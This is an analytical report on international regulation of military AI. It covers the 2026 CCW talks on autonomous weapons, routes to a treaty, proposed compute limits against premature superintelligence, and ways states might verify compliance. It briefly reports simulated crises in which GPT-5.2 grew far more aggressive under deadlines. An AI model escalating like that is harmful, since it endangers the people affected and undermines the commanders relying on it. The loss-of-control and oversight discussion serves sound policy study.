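Since 2024 the CCW's expert group had had the task of drawing up elements for a possible agreement that every member could accept, while leaving open whether that agreement would be legally binding (United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore list what an agreement might contain, but had no authority to negotiate one.

The talks finished on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript from the following week, records how delegates described the result. It is a set of non-binding elements that describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and confirm that the law of war applies to it. The elements treat control and human judgement as necessary for complying with that law. They also list ways to reduce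 risk and bias and to keep people accountable.

Agreeing on the description was an achievement in itself, since the United States told the meeting that the group had long failed to agree on one. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft from the group, treated such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, so a drone and a separate computer that chooses its targets could count as one system. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record on the last day how the group understood the new version. Under this understanding, whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The description covers a weapon if the people planning the attack give it only a category of target, such as "tanks", and it decides which tanks to attack. Weapons are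 excluded if the planners have themselves chosen a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation.

The group also removed a good deal from its text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. Norway regretted the loss of a rule that a person must authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Brazil complained that the text no longer recognises the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The July draft had already left out the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people.

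Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate weapons, and the deletions don't change that. But they remove the measures by which an engineer or a foreign government might judge whether a particular weapon is indiscriminate. A requirement to "comply with the law" can't itself be tested on a firing range.

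Governments interpret even the remaining words differently. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" only restates duties a state already has, that the text doesn't require constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become a basis for a binding instrument. A negotiator who treats the elements as settled treaty language will probably have to argue over many of them again.

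### Three weapons under the rules

A warship's last defence against missiles is often an automatic gun such as the American Phalanx, which finds incoming missiles with its own radar. Its effective range is roughly 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds, so nobody could approve each shot. The gun fits the September description because it can choose its own targets. A treaty of the kind the Red Cross wants would still allow it, because missiles are military by nature, the gun covers a small area, and the crew can switch it off.

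The conditions of use would still matter. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse a missile. Several rounds hit the Missouri. A useful rule would specify when crews should keep the gun out of automatic mode, for example when friendly ships are in the line of fire or the ship is in a busy port.

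A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself by hitting it. It may have one mode in which it only follows a target its operator has chosen, and another in which it searches a valley for any vehicle that looks military. The chair's reading refers to what a weapon can do, so the munition would probably count as autonomous even when its operator leaves the search mode off.

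In search mode, the munition would be legal only under certain conditions. The Red Cross's rule would let it attack tanks but not trucks, since civilians also drive trucks. A time limit of ten minutes would suit a munition sent against a column that a scout has just seen. Human control would be the hardest condition to meet, because jamming often cuts the radio link and is one of the main reasons for giving the munition autonomy. A treaty could require the munition to abandon the attack if it loses the link, but an army facing heavy jamming would then have little use for it. Negotiators might accept strict limits on time, area and target in place of a working link.

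The last case is a swarm of 50 small drones that hunt people carrying rifles. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian in 200 for a fighter, and the swarm observes 2,000 civilians in a town. It would mark ten of them for attack. The Red Cross would ban this swarm everywhere. Under the September elements, its owner could argue that it was lawful over a trench with no civilians nearby, and the dispute would then be about whether the software could recognise soldiers who were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

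Human soldiers also shoot people who are trying to surrender, and machines may one day do so less often. But an army would give up less under a ban than it might seem, because it could keep its drones and have a person approve each attack. It would lose the speed and numbers that a swarm is meant to provide. A ban would also need a clear boundary between targeting people and targeting objects, which is hard to draw when a drone is programmed to attack motorcycles, since every moving motorcycle has a rider.

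### Who wants a binding treaty

According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had called for negotiations by September, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW. That is about 55 per cent of the convention's 128 parties. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 66 such parties a month earlier.

Austria argued at the September meeting that states need legal clarity because differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Mexico thought ten years of discussion had already identified what needed regulating. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups argue that rules should come before armies use these weapons routinely. The Red Cross's representative told the meeting that the group's mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", and that the only sensible next step was therefore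 to write the instrument.

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It says that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, that each state should decide how to exercise human control, and that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, but its argument is more technical. In 2025 it told the expert group that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that states understood differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It wanted the group to spell out the existing rules and the practical measures that help armed forces follow them. In September 2026 it asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions and specialist subgroups. It said work remained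 on how the existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs another review.

The American objection to vague terms is fair. But if governments still need years to work out how the law applies, Russia's claim that the law is already sufficient looks weaker. A manual might settle that question without a treaty, though only for states that chose to follow it.

India wants the talks to stay in the CCW because the major military powers belong to it. It asks states to consider each other's different security situations, and worries that rules could stigmatise a technology or hold back legitimate research. It wants states to deliberate further and share their national practices. Israel also wants to continue in the CCW, but gave fewer reasons. It stressed that the elements leave open what kind of agreement might follow.

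China's position is the least clear. In September it supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2018 position paper it had favoured a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Hardly any army would want such weapons, so the ban would restrict China very little.

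Some governments hold positions between the camps. Norway wants negotiations that aim at binding rules but could also produce guidelines. France could accept a mandate to negotiate but would settle for a different mandate that had consensus. Singapore called binding rules a gold standard but argued that a premature treaty would not meet it if the states with the most capable weapons did not join.

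### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, with large majorities in favour each time. The first resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, and the next by 166 to 3. The Assembly's requests have grown firmer, while the vote totals have changed less. In 2023 it asked for a report. In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 its First Committee approved a text that the Red Cross described as calling for the negotiation of an instrument. Anews reports that the Red Cross counted 163 states in favour, and AFP reported five against.

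Such a vote puts pressure on governments but can't instruct the CCW, whose parties decide by consensus. Their Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Campaigners wanted a protocol within a year.

The conference overran and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The expert group will elaborate the instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

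This goes further than the previous mandate, because the group must now produce an instrument and not just elements of one. The verb "elaborate" also leaves room for a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. But that mandate specified a convention from the start, whereas the Geneva mandate could also end in a political declaration or a code of practice. The Geneva mandate also leaves open which weapons the instrument would ban, and any one government can still reject the result in 2028.

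Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, told reporters that "diplomats are very slow". This technology can change a lot in two years, and drones that now need a pilot to choose the target may not need one by 2028.

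### Three routes to a treaty

Supporters could wait for the CCW, take the subject to the General Assembly, or hold a conference of their own.

| Route | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | The parties, normally by consensus | Any party | Blinding laser weapons, 1995; explosive remnants of war, 2003 |
| Treaty through the General Assembly | A majority of UN members | No single state, if the rules allow votes | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013; nuclear weapons ban, 2017 |
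| Separate conference | Any government willing to host it | Nobody outside the conference | Anti-personnel mines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 |

The CCW lets each party choose which protocols to accept. This should make agreement easier, since the United States or Russia could let a protocol pass and then not join it. They resist anyway, presumably because a protocol would set a standard by which others would judge them. The blinding laser protocol succeeded partly because armies did not yet rely on those weapons, whereas they now rely on drones that steer themselves.

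Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider new protocols. That would take 65 parties, and 70 already favour negotiations. But the article also requires states to adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents would claim the right to block the text as well.

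The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote when a few states block it in a forum that requires consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same in 2028 if the expert group has produced a good text and one or two governments refuse it. The method would work less well if the United States, Russia and India all refused. In 2017 states negotiated the nuclear weapons ban under the Assembly's authority and adopted it by 122 votes to 1, but the nuclear-armed states stayed away and none has joined.

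A separate conference gives its hosts the most freedom. Canada started one on landmines after the CCW agreed to only modest limits in 1996, and Norway started another on cluster munitions when CCW talks stalled ten years later. Both produced outright bans because governments that wanted weaker rules could not block the others. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty on autonomous weapons, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters.

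South Africa wants binding negotiations but cautioned against moving them out of Geneva, since talks in several places could deepen divisions. If supporters of a treaty left now, they would also lose access to American, Russian and Chinese military lawyers, who know best how these weapons work in practice. They would probably do better to use the two years in Geneva to write the strongest text they can, while making clear that they will take it elsewhere if any government vetoes it. That threat is credible only if some government starts preparing a conference well before 2028.

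### A treaty without the main military powers

A treaty made outside the CCW would almost certainly begin without the United States, Russia, Israel and India, and perhaps without China. The landmine ban is the best evidence of what such a treaty could still achieve. None of those five countries joined it, but its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost disappeared. Even outside the treaty, the United States limited its use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula from 2014, though President Trump dropped that limit in 2020 and President Biden restored it in 2022.

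Companies may also respond to a treaty, even if their government hasn't joined it. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced that it would stop making them, citing fewer orders and the political climate. The United States had not joined the ban on cluster munitions, but many of its allies had, and some banks had stopped investing in manufacturers. Textron's product was a fairly simple autonomous weapon, since it scattered warheads that found vehicles by their heat.

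These effects were weakest where governments felt most threatened. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. In November 2024 the United States approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty banning them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, have since left the treaty.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than mines. Many generals had concluded by the 1990s that they could do without anti-personnel mines, while most now expect autonomy to become more important. Mines are also easy to recognise, whereas a legal drone might differ from an illegal one only by a line of code. Verifying that difference is a separate problem. A state that gave up autonomous weapons while its neighbour kept them would have the same reason to leave the treaty as Finland had to leave the mine ban.

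Singapore's objection is therefore strong for weapons used against tanks and ships, where a treaty without the main powers would probably change little on the battlefield. It is weaker for weapons that target people, because fewer armies depend on them so far, the public finds them repugnant, and a ban might keep member states from selling them to governments that would use them on protesters. A treaty can also gain members later, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did when France and China joined in 1992 after staying out for more than 20 years.

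### Treaties on the most capable models

A CCW protocol would not cover several of the systems that worry analysts most. The CCW deals with conventional weapons, so a protocol would not govern nuclear command and would have little bearing on software that advises commanders or breaks into networks. The first binding treaty on AI in general, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence.

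A weapons treaty would also do little about loss of control. This could happen on a laboratory's computers, long before anyone put a model in a weapon, and rules on how armies select targets would not apply there. Some researchers have therefore proposed treaties to limit the development of models that pose this risk, whether by companies or armies.

One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. It contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Outside estimates put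 the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 20 times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

Since nobody can see a calculation from outside, the draft also controls the hardware. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips where inspectors could monitor it. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size poses little threat to the ban. But it could reach 10²² in about 18 days, so some runs in the monitored range could go unnoticed.

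Better training methods would make the limit less effective. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability was halving about every eight months. After a little over two years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what had required 10²⁵. The MIRI team therefore wants to prohibit some research as well, including work on more efficient training. This may be the hardest part to accept, because it would restrict what scientists may study and publish, and much of that work has ordinary civilian uses.

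A government's willingness to sign depends mostly on whether it believes it could control a superintelligent system. If it thinks nobody could, it has a selfish reason to want a limit, which would protect it from its own laboratories as much as from its rival's. A government that expects to keep control would be giving up what might be the largest military advantage in history. It would also have to trust that its rival was not training a model in secret, a far greater risk than a few hidden drones.

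The MIRI team acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a less drastic appeal by scientists and public figures, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and left the specifics to them. That deadline falls a few weeks after a conference at which governments could not agree to "negotiate" even about weapons.

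## Could states check that others comply?

States have a reason to cheat on limits on autonomous weapons or computing clusters if they expect to get away with it. Verification is how parties check whether others keep an agreement, and for older weapons it usually involves counting or measuring something. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. This covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart with a neutron detector. The readings differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, and experts from either country could check the results.

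### Why software is hard to inspect

No instrument can take a comparable reading from an AI model. Some researchers have methods for studying what a model's internal parts do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector with a full copy of a drone's software could test it in a thousand simulated battles and still not know how it would behave in the next one.

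A state could also change its weapons' software once inspectors had left. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), point out that this would be far easier than building more missiles. An update could remove a drone's need for an operator's approval within hours, without changing how the drone looks.

Scharre and Lamberth mention two possible remedies, citing Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021). Inspectors could leave behind a device that alerts them to any change in the software, or engineers could put the essential code on a chip that nobody can rewrite. The device could also cause harm, because a routine update just before a conflict might look like cheating.

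Inspection also exposes secrets. An inspector who studies how a drone recognises tanks will learn which camouflage defeats it. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Jane Vaynman describes this trade-off between transparency and security as a feature of any agreement with monitoring. For some agreements, the loss of security outweighs all the benefits.

### The dead zone

Colin Kahl, in his reply to Sisson, describes a "double-distinguishability problem". It is hard to tell a military drone with AI from one without it, and software with military uses, such as a tool for breaking into networks, may be on both civilian and military computers. A treaty inspector would therefore have trouble deciding which buildings to visit, and then which machines to examine.

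Kahl draws on research into dual-use technology by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that the prospects for arms control depend on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much an inspector would see beyond the technology itself. Arms control has had a different history under each of the four combinations.

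| Technology | Easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in the 1970s | Yes | No | Limits that each side checked by satellite |
| Production of nuclear fuel | No | No | International inspections |
| Warships between the world wars | Yes | Yes | Limits without inspections |
| Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s | No | Yes | Repeated talks, no treaty |

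Long-range missiles are the most useful case because they became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on these missiles, but the Soviet Union launched its missiles and space rockets with the same boosters from the same sites. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American analysts could distinguish them in satellite images, so the United States stopped demanding inspections and the two governments agreed on limits.

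A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and in the late 1970s Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Inspections might have resolved the dispute, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about other military and civilian uses of space. In 1967, West Germany similarly feared that Soviet inspectors would use nuclear inspections to steal industrial secrets. But it accepted the inspections, partly because a visitor to a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft.

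Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely integrated. Politics may explain some of the failures just as well as technology does. But talks on anti-satellite weapons failed again in the late 1980s, while the same two governments were agreeing on intrusive inspections of missiles, so bad relations can't be the whole explanation. The Reagan administration also wanted missile defences in space, which gave it another reason to refuse. Only five of Vaynman and Volpe's cases fall in the dead zone, too few to show that no agreement on AI could work.

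A chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) proposes making military AI easier to recognise. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would give military systems distinct hardware, markers or safety protocols, and companies would join to keep access to government customers. This could help honest states reassure each other in peacetime. It would do less against cheating, because a marker identifies only the systems that carry it. An army at war would also have good reason to remove any marker that helped the enemy pick out its autonomous drones.

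### What earlier bans had in common

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties. They count an agreement as successful if it restrained states, even if a few violated it, and they sort the conditions for success into two groups.

The desirability of arms control depends on how horrible a weapon is relative to its military value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but they are so useful that the states that have them won't give them up. Feasibility depends on whether there is a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, whether armed forces can obey the rule, whether others can check that they do, and how many states have to agree.

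The 1995 ban on blinding lasers met most of these conditions. It is narrow and clear, and armies can still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances but not others did much worse once war began. Submarines and bombers were both subject to such rules, and both ended up attacking targets the rules protected. Negotiators also guess wrong about how new weapons will develop. In 1899 states banned shells whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas, and in 1915 Germany released the gas from cylinders instead. American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules and still worked for years, but they needed only two parties and applied in peacetime.

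Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made almost no difference. Fear that the enemy would respond in kind mattered much more.

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military uses of AI would be as impractical as a ban on industrialisation would have been in the 1890s, partly because there is no agreed definition of AI. In a later journal version, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) say that states could still prohibit particular uses if they defined them clearly and could check compliance. Their reading of the cases is sound, but they do not weight the conditions, so an analyst who already knows that a ban failed can nearly always find a condition it did not meet. The conditions are more useful for comparing two proposed rules than for predicting whether either will last.

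### Seven ways to check

The simplest method is a declaration, in which a state reports what military AI it has and how it controls it. Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design?*, proposes an international registry of annual reports that would include accidents and near misses. A declaration shows only what a government is willing to claim, and a state can defeat it by leaving something out. It still has some value because a defector or a captured weapon can later expose the deception. States could start immediately without any new technology, but the registry was still only a proposal in December 2025.

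Foreign observers at an exercise can watch a system work and see what its operators do. Armies have received such observers for decades, so the technique is mature. Marijan cites press reports that some Israeli operators spent about 20 seconds on each target that software proposed, often just to confirm that it was a man. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so outsiders cannot say how typical this was. An observer who timed operators at an exercise could learn something about it, but the host can defeat the method by slowing the pace or loading different software for the visit.

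Kahl proposes that states exchange testing procedures, which would show whether a state knows how to find faults. But a state could share an excellent manual and ignore it when a weapon fell behind schedule. The science of testing is also weak. In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it had a deadline. Testers would have missed this if their procedure didn't include scenarios with deadlines, even if they had followed it perfectly.

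A sealed event log records each action, such as an operator's approval, along with a short code that software computes from the entry and the previous code. Changing an old entry would change every later code. If one state sends another the latest code each day, the recipient can't read the log but can detect any later changes if the sender ever has to open it. This proves that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the entries were true, and a state could feed the log false approvals or fly some drones without a log. The mathematics is decades old and reliable, but engineers lack a recorder that can be trusted when the state being checked owns it, controls the drone around it and employs the people who supply the data.

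Limits on visible hardware would not require anyone to inspect software. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that if states feared swarms that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily see which ones had nuclear warheads. NIPP, an American institute sceptical of arms control, objects that AI is not a class of weapons that states can count and cap, but a drone ban would only require them to count drones. The ban would also deprive armies of many weapons that nobody objects to. It would be easy to evade, because small drones fit in a garage and soldiers can convert civilian models in an afternoon. Satellites can reliably count warships and large aircraft, but not small drones.

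### Watching the computing clusters

States could check on the training of advanced models by monitoring large computing clusters. A cluster with thousands of chips needs a building, cooling and a great deal of power, so it is much easier to find than a program. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which Washington and Beijing declare in advance every training run above a set size. A joint secretariat would compare records from the chips with inventories and ask for access if they didn't match.

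*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists methods for checking compliance, including checks built into chips, taps on network cables, sensors and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared computation. If they got the same result, that would support the claim that the computing cluster did the declared work.

A state could hide a cluster, or split a run among companies in several countries. It could also stay within the limit and rely on better training methods. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities when given more computing time to answer, which involves no new training run to declare. Inspectors also have to discover a violation early, because they can't undo it once a state has trained a forbidden model and copied it.

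Even honest reports reveal more than intended. A rival might infer from their timing alone how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but in August 2026 he still called it conjecture whether a full system could withstand a hostile state. The alternative is to rely on spies, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China are likely to misread each other's most advanced work.

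A small image-recognition model for a drone needs a tiny fraction of the computing these rules would cover. Cluster monitoring is therefore mainly relevant to loss of control, and perhaps to the most capable cyber agents.

Finally, a state can demonstrate its compliance without waiting for an agreement. In July 1989 Soviet officials let American scientists measure the radiation from a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. A state could invite foreign engineers to choose a drone, open it and confirm that a chip with permanent code blocks the weapon until an approval signal arrives. Such chips already exist. Showing that no other circuit could release the weapon would be harder, and a state could keep a second batch of drones without the chip. A demonstration is most convincing when the restriction would be expensive to remove, for example because a factory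 would have to redesign every drone.

### Do state A's drones wait for approval?

Suppose state A pledges that a person will approve every attack by its armed drones. Its rival, state B, wants to know whether A is keeping its pledge.

| Method | What B could learn | What B would still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Which drones the pledge covers and who may approve an attack | Whether the list is complete |
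| Observed exercise | Whether operators can refuse, and how long they take | Whether A uses the same settings in war |
| Testing procedures | How A checks that a drone holds its fire | Whether each type of drone passed |
| Sealed log | Whether A has rewritten its record of approvals | Whether a person or a program gave them |
| Visible hardware | Whether a drone has a radio or cable that could carry an approval | Whether it waits for one |
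| Cluster monitoring | Whether A is training very large models | Nearly everything about the drones |
| Unilateral demonstration | Whether one drone can fire without a signal | Whether the others match it |

State B would learn more by combining what state A says with what B's own observers see. If A says its operators take two minutes over each attack, and B's observers see them take ten seconds, either the statement or the observation is misleading.

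Random inspection gives less assurance than it seems to, because software can be changed after the inspectors leave. Suppose state A has 1,000 armed drones and lets state B's engineers examine any 50. If 50 of the 1,000 can attack without approval, B has about a 93 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only ten can, the chance is about 40 per cent. Many missile inspectors would be content with the higher figure, but B has checked only the software installed that day, and A could update all 1,000 drones that night.

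The best evidence might come from combat, when A's drones were already attacking B's soldiers. If B jams every link to one of A's drones, and the drone then attacks a truck that arrived after the jamming began, probably nobody approved that target. A could reply that one channel had stayed open, or that an officer had approved every vehicle on that road in advance. B could examine the wreckage to find out.

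Proof of human approval would also leave out much of what people want from human control. On 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and the Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation that found the likely cause was old data processed by the Maven targeting system. The data still classified the site as a military compound, and a perfect log of human approvals would not have corrected that error.

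### Is verification indispensable?

Governments often act as if verification were necessary for an agreement. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, the only category that needed inspectors.

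Daley uses the episode to argue that the amount of checking that counts as "adequate" is a political choice. The negotiators could use physics to estimate how small an explosion their instruments might miss, but not to decide how much risk to accept. He expects a similar spiral with AI, in which fear of spying restricts access, the remaining doubt leads opponents of a deal to demand more access, and that demand increases the fear of spying.

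But when Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, they found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight of any kind. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues regard agreements without oversight as fragile, but their count can't show this because it doesn't measure whether states complied. Even treaties with detailed inspections have ended. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

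The best case for doing without inspectors is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war. It had no means of verification, and states could still make and store gas. CNAS recounts that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the ban would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. Armies in the Second World War carried gas so they could retaliate. In December 1943, German bombers sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. It was carrying some 2,000 mustard gas bombs, which the Americans had sent in case Germany used gas first.

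The main powers in Europe did not use gas against each other on the battlefield, though Germany murdered people with it in its camps. Italy had used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China, both against enemies that could do little to retaliate. This suggests that deterrence was the main reason the European powers held back. The ban still helped by setting the same simple rule for everyone, and gas was easier to give up because soldiers had masks.

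The Biological Weapons Convention also lacked inspectors, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union, which joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The most important difference is probably what each agreement banned. Soldiers notice a gas attack at once and usually know who launched it, so they can retaliate, whereas a state can break a ban on possession in a laboratory for years without outsiders finding out.

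On this reading, rules for military AI can work without inspectors if the victim would see a violation or if a state would gain little by cheating. For example, a ship's crew would see another ship break a minimum-distance rule. A state would arguably gain little by breaking a ban on using AI to transmit nuclear launch orders, because a false order would endanger that state too.

Human approval of ordinary drone strikes meets neither condition. An army that dropped the requirement would gain speed, and its enemy usually couldn't tell, so the enemy wouldn't know when to retaliate. The natural threat is to drop the requirement for one's own drones too, but that would mean accepting more accidents. Two rivals who wanted this pledge to hold would do well to add a rule that anyone can check by looking, such as keeping armed drones away from a disputed border.

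## Which form covers which risks?

A rule that keeps armed drones away from a disputed border may prevent a clash there, but it does not protect people living under the same drones elsewhere. Each of the four forms has gaps of this kind. The table rates the forms by what governments have adopted or discussed in detail, so the treaty in the last column is the proposed one on autonomous weapons. A form addresses a risk directly if its rules apply to the step where the harm begins, and indirectly if it improves something else, such as information or training, that makes the harm less likely or less severe. The ratings do not account for whether states would comply.

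| Risk | Confidence-building measures | Risk-reduction measures | Arrangements | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Helps indirectly | Addresses directly | Helps indirectly | Helps indirectly |
| Unintended escalation | Addresses directly | Addresses directly | Helps indirectly | Helps indirectly |
| Nuclear use | Helps indirectly | Addresses directly | Helps indirectly | Leaves untouched |
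| Harm to civilians | Leaves untouched | Addresses directly | Helps indirectly | Addresses directly |
| Spread to states and armed groups | Leaves untouched | Leaves untouched | Addresses directly | Helps indirectly |
| Loss of control | Helps indirectly | Helps indirectly | Helps indirectly | Leaves untouched |

Risk-reduction measures come out best in the table, ahead of treaties. A state can use them to limit any system it owns, including its nuclear command, and can apply them where an error would start. Their main weakness, which the table doesn't show, is that a government can cancel them, as Trump did with Biden's guidance on AI in nuclear decisions after about 20 months.

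The treaty gets a low rating on accidents because the CCW expert group's September elements no longer mention reliability or predictability, so it would help mainly by limiting how long a faulty weapon can operate and how far it can travel. It gets a low rating on escalation because the CCW's rules apply in armed conflict, but the frigate and the uncrewed vessel in the earlier example met in peacetime.

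The treaty would not address the risk of nuclear use, partly because the CCW covers only conventional weapons. Another reason is that the Red Cross's proposal would allow autonomous attacks on objects that are military by nature, such as mobile missile launchers. A drone that hunted a rival's nuclear launchers could therefore be legal and still push that rival towards using them early.

Confidence-building measures also protect civilians, since preventing a war saves more of them than any rule on targeting. The table counts this benefit under escalation because, once a war is under way, a hotline between headquarters does little to reduce the harm that targeting systems cause civilians.

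No form addresses loss of control directly. A failure report could warn a rival that a system no longer responds to commands, and a shut-off switch could limit the damage, but neither affects how a company trains a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would affect training, but it is far from adoption.

The cells with the best rating also have gaps. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have addressed the old data that probably led to the Minab school strike, because it would not cover decision-support systems. Only national limits and loosely worded declarations deal with such errors. Supplier arrangements address the spread of weapons directly, but they would do little to stop a swarm built from off-the-shelf parts.

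### Why binding agreements are often modest

Governments that find a gap often ask for a treaty to fill it. Political scientists and lawyers who have studied what a legal duty adds to an agreement treat it as only one of several features negotiators can choose.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international commitments along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds states. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority they give third parties, such as courts, to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes. Negotiators can set each dimension high or low independently of the others. The American-Soviet arms control treaties, for example, rate high on obligation and precision but low on delegation.

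A vague rule can work if somebody has the authority to interpret it. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community contained imprecise rules on competition, which European courts and officials gradually turned into a detailed body of law. The September elements use equally vague words, such as "control" and "judgement", but nobody has the authority to settle what they mean. As long as armed forces refuse to be judged by outsiders, the wording has to be precise.

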